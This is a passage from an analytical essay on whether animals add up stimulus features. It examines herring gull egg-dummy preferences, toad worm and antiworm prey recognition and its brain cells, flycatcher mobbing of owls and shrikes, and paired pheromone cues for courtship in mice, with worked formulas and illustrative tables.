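If the gull ignored speckling on a green egg, the densely speckled green dummy would match a reference dummy of 1.40 instead of 1.68, which would indicate an interaction. The method avoids the ceiling and floor effects that distort percentages because it uses only the point at which the gull changes its choice.

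The method still needs a correct scale for size. If the gull responds to differences in length instead of ratios, green adds 0.40 of a normal length and dense speckling adds 0.20, so a normal-sized dummy with both would match a reference dummy of 1.60. That is hard to tell from the 1.68 predicted by ratios. At half size, the difference scale predicts 1.10, larger than a normal egg, and the ratio scale predicts 0.84, smaller than one. The place preference provides a separate check, because the experimenter can measure it with both small and large dummies to see whether the ratio or the difference stays the same. Baerends and Kruijt expressed their results as ratios.

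### What the gulls preferred

**Size.** The models ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, or one-eighth to eight times its volume. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger models throughout this range, but they also had a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size.

**Shape.** Models that were broader or longer than normal did slightly worse than those of normal proportions, unless they were large enough for size to make up for it. Cylinders and prisms also did worse than egg shapes, but Delius noted that the loss was perhaps smaller than expected, since the gulls still retrieved and incubated them. The museum puts more stress on shape. In its account, no gull retrieves a flat egg and square eggs are unpopular, but a gull will do anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. In this last case, size and rounding together make up for the wrong outline.

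Gulls make similar choices outside experiments. In *Foreign Objects in Bird Nests*, Conover reported pebbles or other round objects in up to 10% of ring-billed gull nests and 6% of California gull nests in some colonies in Washington State. These objects were closer to gull eggs in size and shape than randomly selected pebbles were. This fits a preference for egg-like objects, but round pebbles are also easier to roll, which may explain some of the match.

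The gulls preferred green as a ground colour, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red. If they had compared each dummy with a picture of a typical egg, they should have preferred brown, which was closest to the most common ground colour of real eggs. Blue came fourth, though herring gulls occasionally lay bluish eggs.

According to the museum's page, the gulls are uninterested in colour and not much concerned about the dots. Both accounts could be right if colour has a small effect and size a large one. Almost any obvious difference in size would outweigh a colour that had the same effect as a 10% increase in length, and an observer comparing giant eggs with small ones could easily miss the effect of colour. But "uninterested" is too strong, because the worst colours made gulls break off incubation.

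**Brightness and speckling.** Dummies did better with a lighter ground, darker speckles, more speckles and smaller speckles. These four effects may come from fewer than four features. A light ground and dark speckles both increase contrast. If the gull's score depends on the difference between the lightness of the ground, L, and that of the speckles, D, then

w(L − D) = wL − wD,

which is itself a weighted sum, with a positive weight for the lightness of the ground and a negative weight for that of the speckles. Plain dummies could show whether contrast is the whole explanation, because a lighter ground should not help a dummy that has no speckles to contrast with it.

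The number and size of speckles may similarly both reflect the total length of edge between dark and light. If each round speckle is replaced by four round speckles with a quarter of its area, the dark area stays the same but the total edge doubles. A gull that responded to edges would then seem to prefer both more speckles and smaller ones. How the speckles are described matters for a test of summation, because two measurements of one underlying feature need not add.

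### Several features at once

The group then tested dummies that differed in size, shape, colour and speckling at once. According to Delius, the results suggested that the four features contribute additively to a dummy's value for retrieval. This extends the evidence for the rule from Leong's single pair of markings to four kinds of feature, in a different class of animal and for a response unrelated to fighting.

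The evidence would be stronger if the group had fixed the features, the scale and the pairs before starting. Averages over gulls can also hide interactions. If dense speckling increases preference more on green eggs than on brown ones for half the birds, and less for the other half, the average can look perfectly additive even though the effects don't add up in any individual bird. Researchers can check for this by testing each gull in sequence, if each bird makes enough choices.

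The group also combined the preferred features in one dummy. It had normal proportions and dense, dark speckling on a green ground, and it was 50% larger than a normal egg. If that figure refers to length, the dummy had more than three times the normal volume. The gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that releases a response more strongly than the natural object does. One would expect this result if the gull adds up features and subtracts nothing for departures from a normal egg.

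The standard dummies, which the group painted to imitate natural eggs, were less effective than the real eggs, and Delius thought the authors had not adequately explained why. Real eggs must have had some advantage that the paint and the model did not reproduce, perhaps in their texture or in colours that people do not see. Call this advantage d, so that

V(real egg) = V(standard dummy) + d.

The gulls preferred the composite dummy to the real egg, so its extra size, green ground and denser speckling must together have added more than d. If the group had found the missing feature and added it to the composite, the gulls might have preferred the composite by an even wider margin. An unknown feature is a problem for the claim that the tests covered every relevant feature, but it does not invalidate a comparison between two dummies that both lack it.

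### Fear of large eggs

The preference for normal size is harder to explain as a simple sum, because if every increase in size added value, the gulls would prefer the larger dummies. The authors concluded from the birds' behaviour that the larger dummies frightened them. If so, increasing an egg's size makes it more attractive to retrieve, but beyond some point also makes the gull tend to avoid it.

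Fear can explain why gulls show an extra preference for eggs of normal size. If any egg larger than a familiar one frightens a nervous gull enough to put it off, the gull will prefer the largest dummy that does not frighten it, which is one of normal size. A bolder gull will take a larger one. Tests on a mix of nervous and bold gulls would then show preference rising with size, plus an extra preference for the normal egg, as the researchers found.

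The gulls may instead have learned the size of their own eggs, since they came to prefer unusual dummies after incubating them. Small eggs could distinguish this explanation from fear of large objects. If familiarity explains the preference, gulls that have incubated half-sized eggs should shift towards that size, which fear gives them no reason to do.

Evidence from the black-headed gull independently supports the idea that fear limits the effect of size. This gull carries the empty shell away from the nest soon after a chick hatches, which makes the brood harder for predators to find. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, put out dummy shells that differed in colour, shape, size and distance from the nest. The gulls removed dummies of widely varying size, but very large rings frightened them, which interfered with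 removal. Tinbergen and colleagues warned that the counts from their mass tests did not accurately measure responsiveness to the shell, because other tendencies also affected the counts. The same warning applies to the herring gull's choices, although the sequential method at least lets an experimenter watch how each bird behaves.

Fear does not by itself violate the rule. If it depends only on size, the score of an egg is

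V = a(size) − f(size) + colour + speckling + …,

where a is the attraction of size and f the effect of fear. The first two terms combine into a single function of size, and everything still adds. But if fear depends on the strangeness of the whole egg, so that a giant red egg is more frightening than its size and colour would each suggest, the features interact. The way to find out is to measure the worth of a colour on small dummies and again on large ones.

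Fear also makes size a poor measure at the upper end. In the worked example, the large composite dummy should match a brown egg 2.52 times the normal length, which is larger than any dummy the group used. Even if the group had made one, the gulls might have avoided it out of fear, leading the experimenter to overestimate the composite's value. The half-sized composite is easier to measure because its match, at 0.84 times the normal length, lies within the range where fear should play little part.

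### Delius's criticisms

Delius agreed that sequential testing is better than mass screening, but he thought the authors had not explained the rules of their "game" well enough for others to repeat it easily. The book's test protocols suggested to him "a good deal of arbitrariness". He softened this criticism by adding that good ethologists are usually better than standard methods.

If the experimenter chose each new pair of eggs using only the gulls' recorded choices, a later analyst can use all the trials without bias, even if the experimenter followed no fixed rule. But if an experimenter offered smaller eggs to a gull that seemed nervous, and did not record that judgement, the records would mix the effect of size with the bird's mood, and no later analysis could separate the two. Stopping a series as soon as the result looks right also risks bias.

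His second complaint was that the paints on the dummies were not related to the colour scales used to describe real eggs. It is therefore unclear how close the "brown" dummy was to a brown egg. The order of the colours is also hard to interpret, because lighter grounds did better and paints of different colours usually differ in lightness too. If the green paint was lighter than the brown, some of the preference for green may have been a preference for lightness. A match by human eye would not settle how similar the colours look to a gull, because birds have four kinds of colour-sensitive cone and people have three. This is a bigger problem for the claim that gulls prefer green to the natural egg colour than for summation, because an experimenter can measure how the effects of a paint and of speckling add without knowing how the gull sees the paint.

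Delius also wondered whether a modern scaling program would have given a more succinct description of the preferences than the book's many complex tables, and remarked that this "could still be done". Such a program estimates one score for each dummy from all the choices at once. In a common version, the chance that a gull retrieves dummy i before dummy j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ + s))),

where s is the advantage of the side on which i lies. The analyst fits this model twice. The first fit gives each dummy its own score, with no assumption about how features combine. The second builds every score out of a few weights for size, shape, colour and speckling. If the second fit predicts the choices nearly as well as the first, the features add.

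A scaling analysis would thus test whether the contributions are additive, instead of relying on the judgement that they look additive. But there may be too few trials for a sensitive test. With 200 dummies, the first model has 199 free scores, since only differences between scores affect the choices. Nearly 1,000 trials provide about five for each free score, which is probably enough to reveal a large interaction, such as speckles that work only on green eggs, but too few to reveal a modest one.

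### Weights that depend on the task

The gulls' preferences for eggs are largely specific to incubation. The authors compared these preferences with the herring gull's responses to objects in several other situations, using their own work and the literature, and found that the combination of features that worked best for retrieval and brooding did not carry over to those situations. The weight of a feature therefore depends on the response, as with red in the jewel fish. Shell removal in the black-headed gull shows how far weights can differ, though this comparison also crosses species. Green dummies led to very few removals, while white and khaki, the normal ground colour of the egg, were particularly effective.

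Experience also changes the weights of the stimulus features. Herring gulls that had incubated peculiar dummies later preferred to retrieve them, unless this went against a strong spontaneous preference. In a pilot test by Tinbergen and colleagues, black-headed gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black shells than other gulls did. Baerends had already questioned at a 1949 symposium in Cambridge whether the responses that Lorenz called innate were free of learning.

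Delius was surprised that herring gulls have such definite yet arbitrary preferences, and that the combination they prefer does not match their own eggs. He attributed the mismatch to a lack of selection for precise recognition, which is plausible for a bird that usually has only its own eggs in front of it. According to Noble and Lehrman's *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, Tinbergen had concluded in 1936 that herring gulls returning to the nest use the eggs to orient themselves much less than terns do. Other females often lay in American coots' nests, so a coot that preferred any large, green, speckled egg to its own would raise other birds' chicks. Coots reject about a third of these foreign eggs, recognising them by features such as colour, according to Science Trends' *The Push-Me-Pull-Me Allure Of Bird Eggs*.

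The monograph rejects both the innate releasing mechanism and simple sensory filters as explanations of how gulls select eggs. It proposes another mechanism, which Delius thought somewhat plain but closer to reality than any of the earlier ideas. He found the monograph's analysis of motivation difficult to follow, and it did not seem to him to support the simple model drawn from it.

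## Prey recognition in the toad

Herring gulls preferred larger dummy eggs until the eggs were big enough to frighten them. For a hunting common toad (*Bufo bufo*), extra length can make an object more or less attractive as prey. Lengthening a small moving bar along its direction of movement makes the toad hunt it more, while adding the same length across that direction makes the toad hunt it less and eventually ignore it. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a neurobiologist at the University of Kassel, began studying this effect in the 1960s and traced it from the toad's behaviour to single cells in its brain.

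### Bars and squares in motion

Ewert put a toad in a small glass cylinder and moved a piece of black cardboard around it at constant speed against a white background. A toad turns to face prey it notices to one side. Because the cardboard kept moving, the toad had to keep turning to face it, and Ewert counted the turns per minute. The toad turns before it stalks, fixates and snaps, so turning shows whether it has taken the object for prey before touching or tasting it.

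Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, give the details of a test with 20 toads. The cardboard passed 70 mm from the toad's eye at 20 degrees a second. The starting shape was a square with sides of 2.5 mm, which covers about 2 degrees of the toad's view. Ewert and his colleagues stretched it to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its length, either along the movement or across it. A related series enlarged the square in both directions at once. The results were as follows:

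- **Bar along the movement** (2.5 mm high and 2.5 to 25 mm long). The toads turned more often as the bar grew longer, up to a limit. The laboratory called this shape a "worm".
- **Bar across the movement** (2.5 mm long and 2.5 to 25 mm high). The toads turned less often with every increase in height. The laboratory called this an "antiworm".
- **Square.** The turning rate rose until the sides were about 10 mm long and then fell. Toads avoid large moving squares by crouching or fleeing.

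It was once disputed whether toads respond steadily less to a bar oriented across its direction of movement as the bar gets taller. A 1976 review by Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls credited Ewert with finding that toads respond most to such bars when they are 8 degrees high, which is about 10 mm at this distance. If so, extra height would strengthen the response up to that point and weaken it only beyond. Ewert and colleagues replied that the review had misreported their results and that the response falls continuously from the small square onwards.

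Turns per minute are a convenient measure, but effects that add in this unit will not add when measured as the size of the turn. At 20 degrees a second, the cardboard travels 1,200 degrees a minute. A toad that keeps up with it turns 30 times a minute if its average turn is 40 degrees, and 40 times if its average turn is 30 degrees, so the rate is inversely proportional to the size of the turn. Suppose that a toad turns 20 times a minute towards a bare dummy, 30 times if the dummy has either of two features, and 40 times if it has both. Each feature adds 10 turns a minute, whether or not the other is present. The corresponding turns measure 60, 40 and 30 degrees. Each feature alone shortens the turn by 20 degrees, so adding the two reductions would predict a turn of 20 degrees for the dummy with both, rather than 30.

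To compare the two orientations of a bar, Ewert and colleagues used a measure of contrast,

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A),

where R_W is the response to the worm and R_A the response to the same bar as an antiworm. D is +1 if the toad hunts only the worm, 0 if it makes no distinction and −1 if it hunts only the antiworm. Rates of 30 and 10 turns a minute give D = 0.5, and so do rates of 15 and 5. A toad that is half as hungry will thus have the same D, provided that hunger multiplies both rates. But D is +1 whenever the toad ignores the antiworm, whether it turns towards the worm 30 times a minute or once.

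The toad's preference depends on the bar's orientation relative to its direction of movement, regardless of its orientation to the ground. Ewert's summary of his research, *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that toads treat a horizontal bar as a worm when it moves horizontally and as an antiworm when it moves vertically. A toad therefore still treats a millipede as prey when the millipede climbs a blade of grass.

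### Why separate features cannot explain the preference

A bar measuring 2.5 by 20 mm has the same length, area (50 mm²), colour, contrast and speed whether it moves along its long axis (the worm) or across it (the antiworm). Any score built from length, area and movement must therefore be the same for both, whether the formula is a weighted sum, a product or something else. These features leave out the property that matters to the toad, which is the bar's orientation relative to its direction of movement.

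The obvious fix is to add the missing information as two more features, the bar's orientation and its direction of movement, which gives four combinations.

| | Moves horizontally | Moves vertically |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal bar** | worm: strong response | antiworm: weak response |
| **Vertical bar** | antiworm: weak response | worm: strong response |

Now a formula can distinguish the worm from the antiworm, but a sum still cannot. Let h and v be the amounts that a horizontal and a vertical bar contribute to the score, and let H and V be the amounts that horizontal and vertical movement contribute. The left column requires

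h + H > v + H, and therefore h > v.

The right column requires

v + V > h + V, and therefore v > h.

They cannot both be true, so no choice of weights will produce the toad's preferences. Changing the response scale will not help, because the argument uses only the order of the responses.

The same difficulty arises for some proposals about the toad's brain. In one, based on recordings and cell staining in salamanders, three kinds of retinal cell feed separate pathways to the hindbrain. One pathway carries size and contrast, another movement, and the third the general level of light. If the hindbrain merely added the three signals, an amphibian wired this way could not tell a worm from an antiworm. Ewert objected that the cells running from the toad's midbrain to its hindbrain each respond to size, contrast and movement together, so the brain must combine these properties before the signals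 reach the hindbrain.

### Measuring length relative to movement

The problem disappears if the experimenter instead describes each shape by its extent along the direction of movement, l, and its extent across it, q. The worm has l = 20 mm and q = 2.5 mm, and the antiworm has l = 2.5 mm and q = 20 mm. If l has a positive weight in the sum and q a negative one, the worm scores higher than the antiworm whichever direction they move in. Both quantities are configurational features, because the experimenter can measure them only by relating the cardboard's shape to its path.

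Fixed weights per millimetre are still not enough, because they would make the score of a square rise or fall steadily with its size. Nor is the ratio of l to q, which Ewert describes as a criterion for prey, enough by itself. The ratio is 1 for every square, but toads hunt squares of 10 mm and flee from much larger ones. The sum has to allow each extent its own curve, so that

score = gain(l) − loss(q).

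The following table uses invented numbers to show that a sum of this kind can produce all three series.

| Length (mm) | Gain from this length along | Loss from this length across | Score of bar along | Score of bar across | Score of square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 26 | 10 | 26 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 | 32 | 30 | 32 | −20 | 2 |
| 25 | 33 | 40 | 33 | −30 | −7 |

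The toad responds more strongly with each increase in the length of a bar that lies along the direction of movement, and less strongly with each increase in the length of a bar that lies across it. Its response to a square is strongest at 10 mm, because the gain from extra length levels off while the loss from extra height speeds up.

The squares also provide a test, because their scores follow from the other two series. A square's score must equal that of the bar of the same length along the movement, plus that of the bar of the same height across it, minus that of the small square, which both bar scores include. For the 10 mm square this gives 26 + 0 − 10 = 16, as in the table.

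The test fails at the larger sizes if the experimenter has only counts of turns. A toad cannot turn fewer than zero times a minute, so a score of −20 is recorded as 0. The prediction for the 20 mm square then becomes 32 + 0 − 10 = 22, but the toad turns only twice. The experimenter would report a strong interaction between l and q even though the toad adds them exactly. Ewert concluded that the influences of l and q interact in the response to squares, and that they combine non-linearly in the most selective cells in the toad's brain. Some of this may be a real departure from addition, and some may come from the floor at zero, which also applies to a cell's firing rate.

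Adding a small vertical piece on top of a horizontal bar significantly reduces prey-catching. This partly supports summation, since extra height reduces the response to a long bar as well as to a tiny square. To show that the reduction is the same in both cases, the experimenter would have to measure it at several lengths.

### The prey-selective cells

In a toad, most of the optic nerve runs to the optic tectum, the main visual centre of the midbrain, and some runs to the pretectum, a region of the thalamus just in front of the tectum. Ewert (1974) passed an electric current through each area. Stimulating the tectum made the toad turn, snap and clean its mouth, as if it had caught prey, whereas stimulating the thalamus made it crouch or take up a defensive posture.

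To find cells that might account for the preference for worms, Ewert and colleagues showed the stretched bars to paralysed toads and recorded the firing of six classes of cell. They then correlated each class's response curve with the curve for prey-catching, separately for bars stretched along the direction of movement and bars stretched across it.

| Class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for bars across | Correlation for bars along |
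|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5.1 | tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5.2 | tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only T5.2, the prey-selective class, matches the behaviour in both series. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the correlations for bars along the direction of movement do not separate the classes at all, and in the other column R2 comes close to T5.2. A correlation also ignores the overall level of the two curves. Ewert found clearer evidence against a prey detector in the retina by using a ground beetle. R2 and R3 cells fired moderately when the beetle moved along its body axis and more strongly when he moved it sideways, although sideways movement makes a toad ignore or avoid the beetle.

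Recordings from freely moving toads link the T5.2 cells more closely to hunting. When a bar of 2.5 by 20 mm moved as a worm through one cell's receptive field, the cell fired a strong burst and the toad then turned towards the bar. When the same bar moved as an antiworm, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. If the toad was inattentive, the cell responded weakly to the worm and the toad did not hunt, but the cell still fired more to the worm than to the antiworm.

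The experimenters then destroyed part of the pretectum on the same side through a second electrode. The same T5.2 cell now responded strongly to the antiworm, and the toad turned to catch it. After such damage, toads hunt any moving object, including large ones from which they would normally flee. Ewert explains that T5.2 cells receive excitation within the tectum and inhibition from pretectal cells, which respond to how far an object extends at right angles to its movement. The lesion removes this inhibition, and the preference for worms disappears.

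### How close this comes to subtraction

A network model from Ewert's laboratory describes the toad's behaviour very well by subtracting the output of a simulated pretectum from that of a simulated tectum. But the effect of the pretectal lesion does not fit the simplest version of this subtraction, in which excitation grows with l and inhibition with q. Removing the inhibition means ignoring the losses in the invented table. The 20 mm worm would then still score 32, and the antiworm only 10, because it is only 2.5 mm long in the direction of its movement. A toad without a pretectum should therefore still prefer the worm, but the lesioned toads lost that preference.

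One explanation is that the excitation depends on size in either direction. Suppose that it grows with l + q, at e points per millimetre, and that the inhibition grows with q at i points per millimetre. Then

score = e(l + q) − iq = el − (i − e)q.

In an intact toad, the left and right sides are the same sum written in different features, so only a lesion can distinguish them. The left side uses the bar's overall size and its extent across the movement, and the right side uses its extents along and across the movement. Setting i to zero leaves e(l + q), which is equal for the worm and the antiworm, consistent with the result. Alternatively, the T5.2 cells may fire at nearly their maximum once the inhibition has gone, which would hide any remaining difference in excitation. Testing lesioned toads with very small or faint bars, which excite the cells less, could distinguish the two explanations.

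The inhibition may also work by division. One form uses neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that pretectal cells release in the tectum. According to Ewert, it appears to act on the endings of the retina's nerve fibres and make them release less transmitter. If it reduces the release by a fixed proportion, a strong input loses more than a weak one, whereas subtraction would take the same amount from both. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the height of the bar constant, varying its contrast with the background and measuring how much of the cell's response the inhibition removes at each contrast. As with the guppies, taking logarithms would turn division into subtraction, so the answer would again depend on the scale used.

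The strength of the inhibition can also change. The striatum, a part of the forebrain, can weaken it by suppressing the pretectum. In toads with a damaged striatum the inhibition prevails, and they ignore even worms. Learning can weaken the inhibition too. When an experimenter repeatedly offers a toad mealworms by hand, the toad begins to hunt large moving objects, including the hand. Damage to another forebrain area, the posterior ventromedial pallium, erases what the toad has learned and restores its original preference for worms. In the formula, the weight of q falls with hand-feeding and rises again after the pallial damage.

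### Features chosen after the results

The toad's response is not additive if the features are the bar's orientation and direction of movement, but it may be additive if they are l and q. The claim that the toad adds features therefore has a definite meaning only when the features describing the stimulus are specified.

As with the angle of the eye-bar, a defender of Seitz's rule could explain away any interaction by redefining the features afterwards. For two features that are each present or absent, the formula

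score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

fits any four scores whatsoever. It is a weighted sum of three features, one of which is the product of the other two. In the toad's case, let x₁ be +1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one, and let x₂ be +1 for horizontal movement and −1 for vertical movement. The product x₁x₂ is then +1 for every worm and −1 for every antiworm, and the impossible table above becomes a sum with a single term. If products count as features, the rule rules out nothing.

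A test of summation needs different evidence from that used to choose the features. The choice of l and q has itself been tested on separate evidence. Both are defined relative to the direction of movement, and Ewert found the same preference when the bars moved in other directions. This supports the features but is little evidence for the sum, because a toad that multiplied l by some function of q, or combined them in any other way, would also respond identically to a worm moving sideways and a worm moving upwards.

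An experimenter can fit the curves for gain and loss to the two series of bars, then test their sum on other rectangles. Five lengths and five heights make 25 rectangles. The three series cover 13, leaving 12 others, such as a bar 20 mm long and 5 mm high. The most useful ones would draw a moderate number of turns, well above zero. White shapes on a black background offer another test. Toads still prefer white worms to white antiworms, but they distinguish poorly between a white antiworm and a white square of the same height. If l and q add, the square should score higher by the full gain from its extra length. Either the sum fails for white shapes, or both shapes score too low for the difference to show.

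Showing two shapes side by side, as Baerends did with eggs, would avoid some problems of scale, but it may cause a different problem in toads. Ewert's bibliography, *Neuroethology / Neurobiology*, lists a 1969 paper with H.-A. Härter on how prey dummies that move at the same time inhibit prey-catching.

An experimenter could also measure the features independently of the behaviour, by taking the firing rates of the pretectal and tectal cells as the x's. The experimenter could then fit their weights to the toad's responses to half of the shapes and predict its responses to the rest. Ewert already correlated the cells' activity with the behaviour, but he did so one class of cell at a time and never tested a weighted combination.

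Features that work for the toad may not work for other animals. Among the frogs and toads that Ewert studied, the preference for worms was strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs. Zebrafish larvae hunt small moving dots, and their pretectum seems to promote hunting, according to both *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* and *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*. The first paper suggests that the kind of prey may explain the difference from the toad, since a dot has no long axis to compare with its path.

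## Mobbing in flycatchers and courtship in mice

A toad may still be adding features when it chooses a worm, provided that the experimenter measures each shape along and across its direction of movement. The pied flycatcher, a small songbird, presents a different problem for summation. It mobs both owls and shrikes, scolding them with a mixture of calls and movements. Owl features and shrike features both help to release mobbing, but features of one predator do not add to those of the other.

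### Owl features and shrike features

Over 12 years, Curio presented dummies to more than 2,200 territorial flycatchers from three German populations and one Spanish one. He compared their mobbing of dummies with their mobbing of live enemies and concluded that the dummies were a valid substitute. He studied three enemies of similar size, the pygmy owl, the male red-backed shrike and the great spotted woodpecker, and found that flycatchers recognise them by various sign stimuli. Some of the 88 flycatchers he hand-raised without experience of predators mobbed live owls and shrikes, though rather weakly, and he concluded that the recognition is innate.

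Under Seitz's rule it should not matter which predator a feature comes from. Suppose that mobbing starts at a score of T. A dummy with two owl features, worth o₁ and o₂, provokes mobbing, and so does a dummy with two shrike features, worth s₁ and s₂. Then

o₁ + o₂ ≥ T and s₁ + s₂ ≥ T,

so the four features together are worth at least 2T. Now suppose that two mixed dummies, each with one owl feature and one shrike feature, both fail to provoke mobbing. Then

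o₁ + s₁ < T and o₂ + s₂ < T,

so the same four features are worth less than 2T. No set of weights satisfies both conditions, whatever the response scale.

Curio put his finding more loosely, writing that the sign stimuli of the two predators "do not effectively combine". He inferred that the flycatcher has at least two separate perceptual channels, one for owls and one for shrikes, which feed a common mechanism for mobbing.

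The common mechanism can't just add the owl total to the shrike total, because that would be the same as summing all the features together. Either each channel has to reach its own threshold before it contributes, or the stronger channel alone determines the response. A dummy with enough features of both predators to release mobbing through either channel could distinguish these possibilities. It should provoke stronger mobbing than either set of features alone if the channels add whatever exceeds their thresholds, but not if the stronger channel alone determines the response.

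Curio used the two channels to explain why flycatchers respond so weakly to the female red-backed shrike. She lacks the male's bold black mask, and her brown, barred plumage presumably gives her some owl features. If there were only one channel, these would help make up for the missing shrike features. With two, she scores low as both a shrike and an owl.

### Evidence for separate channels

Mixed dummies could also fail if the features are configurational, because an owl's marking on a shrike's body may be in the wrong place to elicit mobbing. The case for channels therefore depends heavily on Curio's other evidence, much of which doesn't involve mixtures.

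The best evidence concerns habituation, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus. Flycatchers that had habituated to a shrike responded to an owl as before. If habituation had fatigued the common mobbing mechanism, the response to the owl should have weakened too. Responding to the owl also did not restore the response to the shrike.

Excitation was also specific to the predator. After responding to an owl, flycatchers responded to a poor owl model that they would otherwise have ignored, but not to an equally ineffective model of a shrike or an unfamiliar bird. If the excitation had remained in the common mechanism, the birds should have responded to all three models, unless the owl model happened to be closest to the threshold.

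Two other findings are easier to explain without channels. In a foreign territory, flycatchers almost stopped responding to shrikes but still responded to owls. A single score could explain this if owls are the stronger stimulus. Suppose that an owl scores 10 and a shrike 6, that mobbing starts at 3, and that being in a foreign territory subtracts 5. The owl still scores 5 and provokes mobbing, but the shrike scores only 1. Curio also found that the same change to both predators affected the response to each differently, which could happen if the response to one was already close to its maximum.

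Differences between individual birds provide further support. Some flycatchers consistently mob more strongly than others: when Curio tested a bird repeatedly with the same dummy, it tended to respond at the same strength each time. If these differences came from the common mechanism, a bird that mobbed owls strongly should also mob shrikes strongly. But Curio found no correlation between an individual's responses to two classes of object, which suggests that the differences arise in the channels.

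### Summation within a channel

Features of the same predator do reinforce each other, but not by simple addition. Curio called the way they interact "stimulus dilation". The name suggests that one feature enlarges the effect of another. He proposed two simple formalisms for the "weighted summation" of sign stimuli, with stimulus dilation as a special case. A formula with this property, though not necessarily one of Curio's, is

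M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂(1 + dx₁),

where M is the motivation to mob and d measures how much the first feature enlarges the effect of the second. If d is 0, the formula is Seitz's rule. If w₁ is 2, w₂ is 3 and d is 1, the features are worth 2 and 3 separately but 8 together.

Curio found dilation both in the mobbing strength he measured and in the underlying motivation he calculated from it. If his calculation is right, the interaction does not come only from the way motivation turns into calls and movements. The sign stimuli became physically more complex, interacted more, or both, from the owl to the shrike to the woodpecker. Plain addition is therefore most likely to hold, at least approximately, for features of the owl.

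Summing features within channels but not between them may help the flycatcher tell predators from harmless birds. Curio found that flycatchers recognise several species of owl and at least two of shrike, but do not mistake harmless birds that resemble them for predators. A new species of owl can lack one feature and still release mobbing if its other owl features add up to enough. If a harmless bird has one feature of an owl and another of a shrike, the two do not add up, because they belong to different channels.

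### Two chemical cues in mice

Two cues promote mounting in male mice when they occur together, though neither has a detectable effect alone. Haga-Yamanaka, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Integrated action of pheromone signals in promoting courtship behavior in male mice*, traced these cues to female urine. Males detect them with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose with more than 300 kinds of receptor for pheromones and related chemicals.

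The researchers removed the ovaries of female mice to keep the animals' own hormones and scents from fluctuating. They painted a test liquid on each female's anogenital area, let it dry for ten minutes and put her in the home cage of a sexually inexperienced male. Urine from females in oestrus, the fertile phase of the cycle, significantly increased the number and duration of mounts, but urine from females outside oestrus did not.

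To find the active chemicals, the researchers recorded from slices of the vomeronasal organ. Two sulphated oestrogens, forms of the hormone that can pass into urine, activated many of the neurons that respond to oestrus urine. Over 60% of the neurons that responded to these oestrogens also responded to oestrus urine, and fewer than 10% responded to other female urine. A different set of neurons responded to urine from any female but not from males. The researchers separated female urine into fractions and found one, T16, that strongly activated receptors for this sex cue.

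They then tested the two cues separately and together.

| Painted on the female | Males tested | Mounting compared with saline |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | 16 | baseline |
| Sulphated oestrogens | 10 | no significant increase |
| T16 | 13 | no significant increase |
| T16 and sulphated oestrogens | 13 | increase, similar to oestrus urine |
| Non-oestrus urine | 14 | no significant increase |
| Non-oestrus urine and sulphated oestrogens | 16 | increase |
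| Oestrus urine | 22 | increase |

The sixth row is a useful check because non-oestrus urine contains the sex cue in its natural form. Adding the oestrogens to this urine had the same kind of effect as adding them to T16. Haga-Yamanaka and colleagues likened the male's response to an AND gate, a circuit that gives an output only when both inputs are on. They suggested that requiring both cues prevents false alarms, since other species may also excrete oestrogens.

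Males that add the effects of the two cues could quite easily produce the published pattern, in which neither cue changed mounting significantly alone but the two together did. If neither cue had any effect alone, adding their effects would predict no change when they are together, so the pattern would indicate an AND gate rather than a sum. But a test on a small group can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that each cue raises mounting by half a standard deviation and that both together raise it by exactly one. With groups of these sizes and roughly normal data, there is about a 40% chance that neither cue will have a significant effect alone but the two together will.

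The conjunction is also less strict than an AND gate. Males sometimes mounted females painted only with saline, so the cues increase mounting but are not necessary for it. The females also still had some of the sex cue, because urine from females without ovaries activates its receptors, though more weakly.

Other work casts doubt on whether males need both cues. *Male mice adjust courtship behavior in response to female multimodal signals* (Ronald, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier results from the same laboratory in which males mounted females at any stage of the estrous cycle. The results may differ because the 2014 study used inexperienced males, and females without ovaries. According to the review *TRICK or TRP?*, surgically removing the vomeronasal organ consistently reduces mating in rodents, but male mice without Trpc2, a gene important for signalling in that organ, mount indiscriminately.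 This is hard to explain if males must detect vomeronasal cues before they will mount. The review cautions, however, that Trpc2 is also active in some neurons outside the organ.

### Telling a conjunction from a threshold

Two cues that have no effect alone could still be summed, because each can fall short of a threshold that they exceed together. Haga-Yamanaka and colleagues used a single dose of T16 and a single dose of the oestrogens, so their results fit both this explanation and a true conjunction.

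Varying the doses of the two cues would distinguish summation from a strict conjunction. If the cues sum, a male that gets more of one needs less of the other. In a strict conjunction, he needs a minimum amount of each, however much he gets of the other. The table gives the least amount of the oestrus cue that would increase mounting, in invented units. The summing male needs a total of 10, and the male that requires both cues needs at least 4 of each.

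| Amount of the sex cue | Least oestrus cue needed: sum | Least oestrus cue needed: conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | no amount is enough |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

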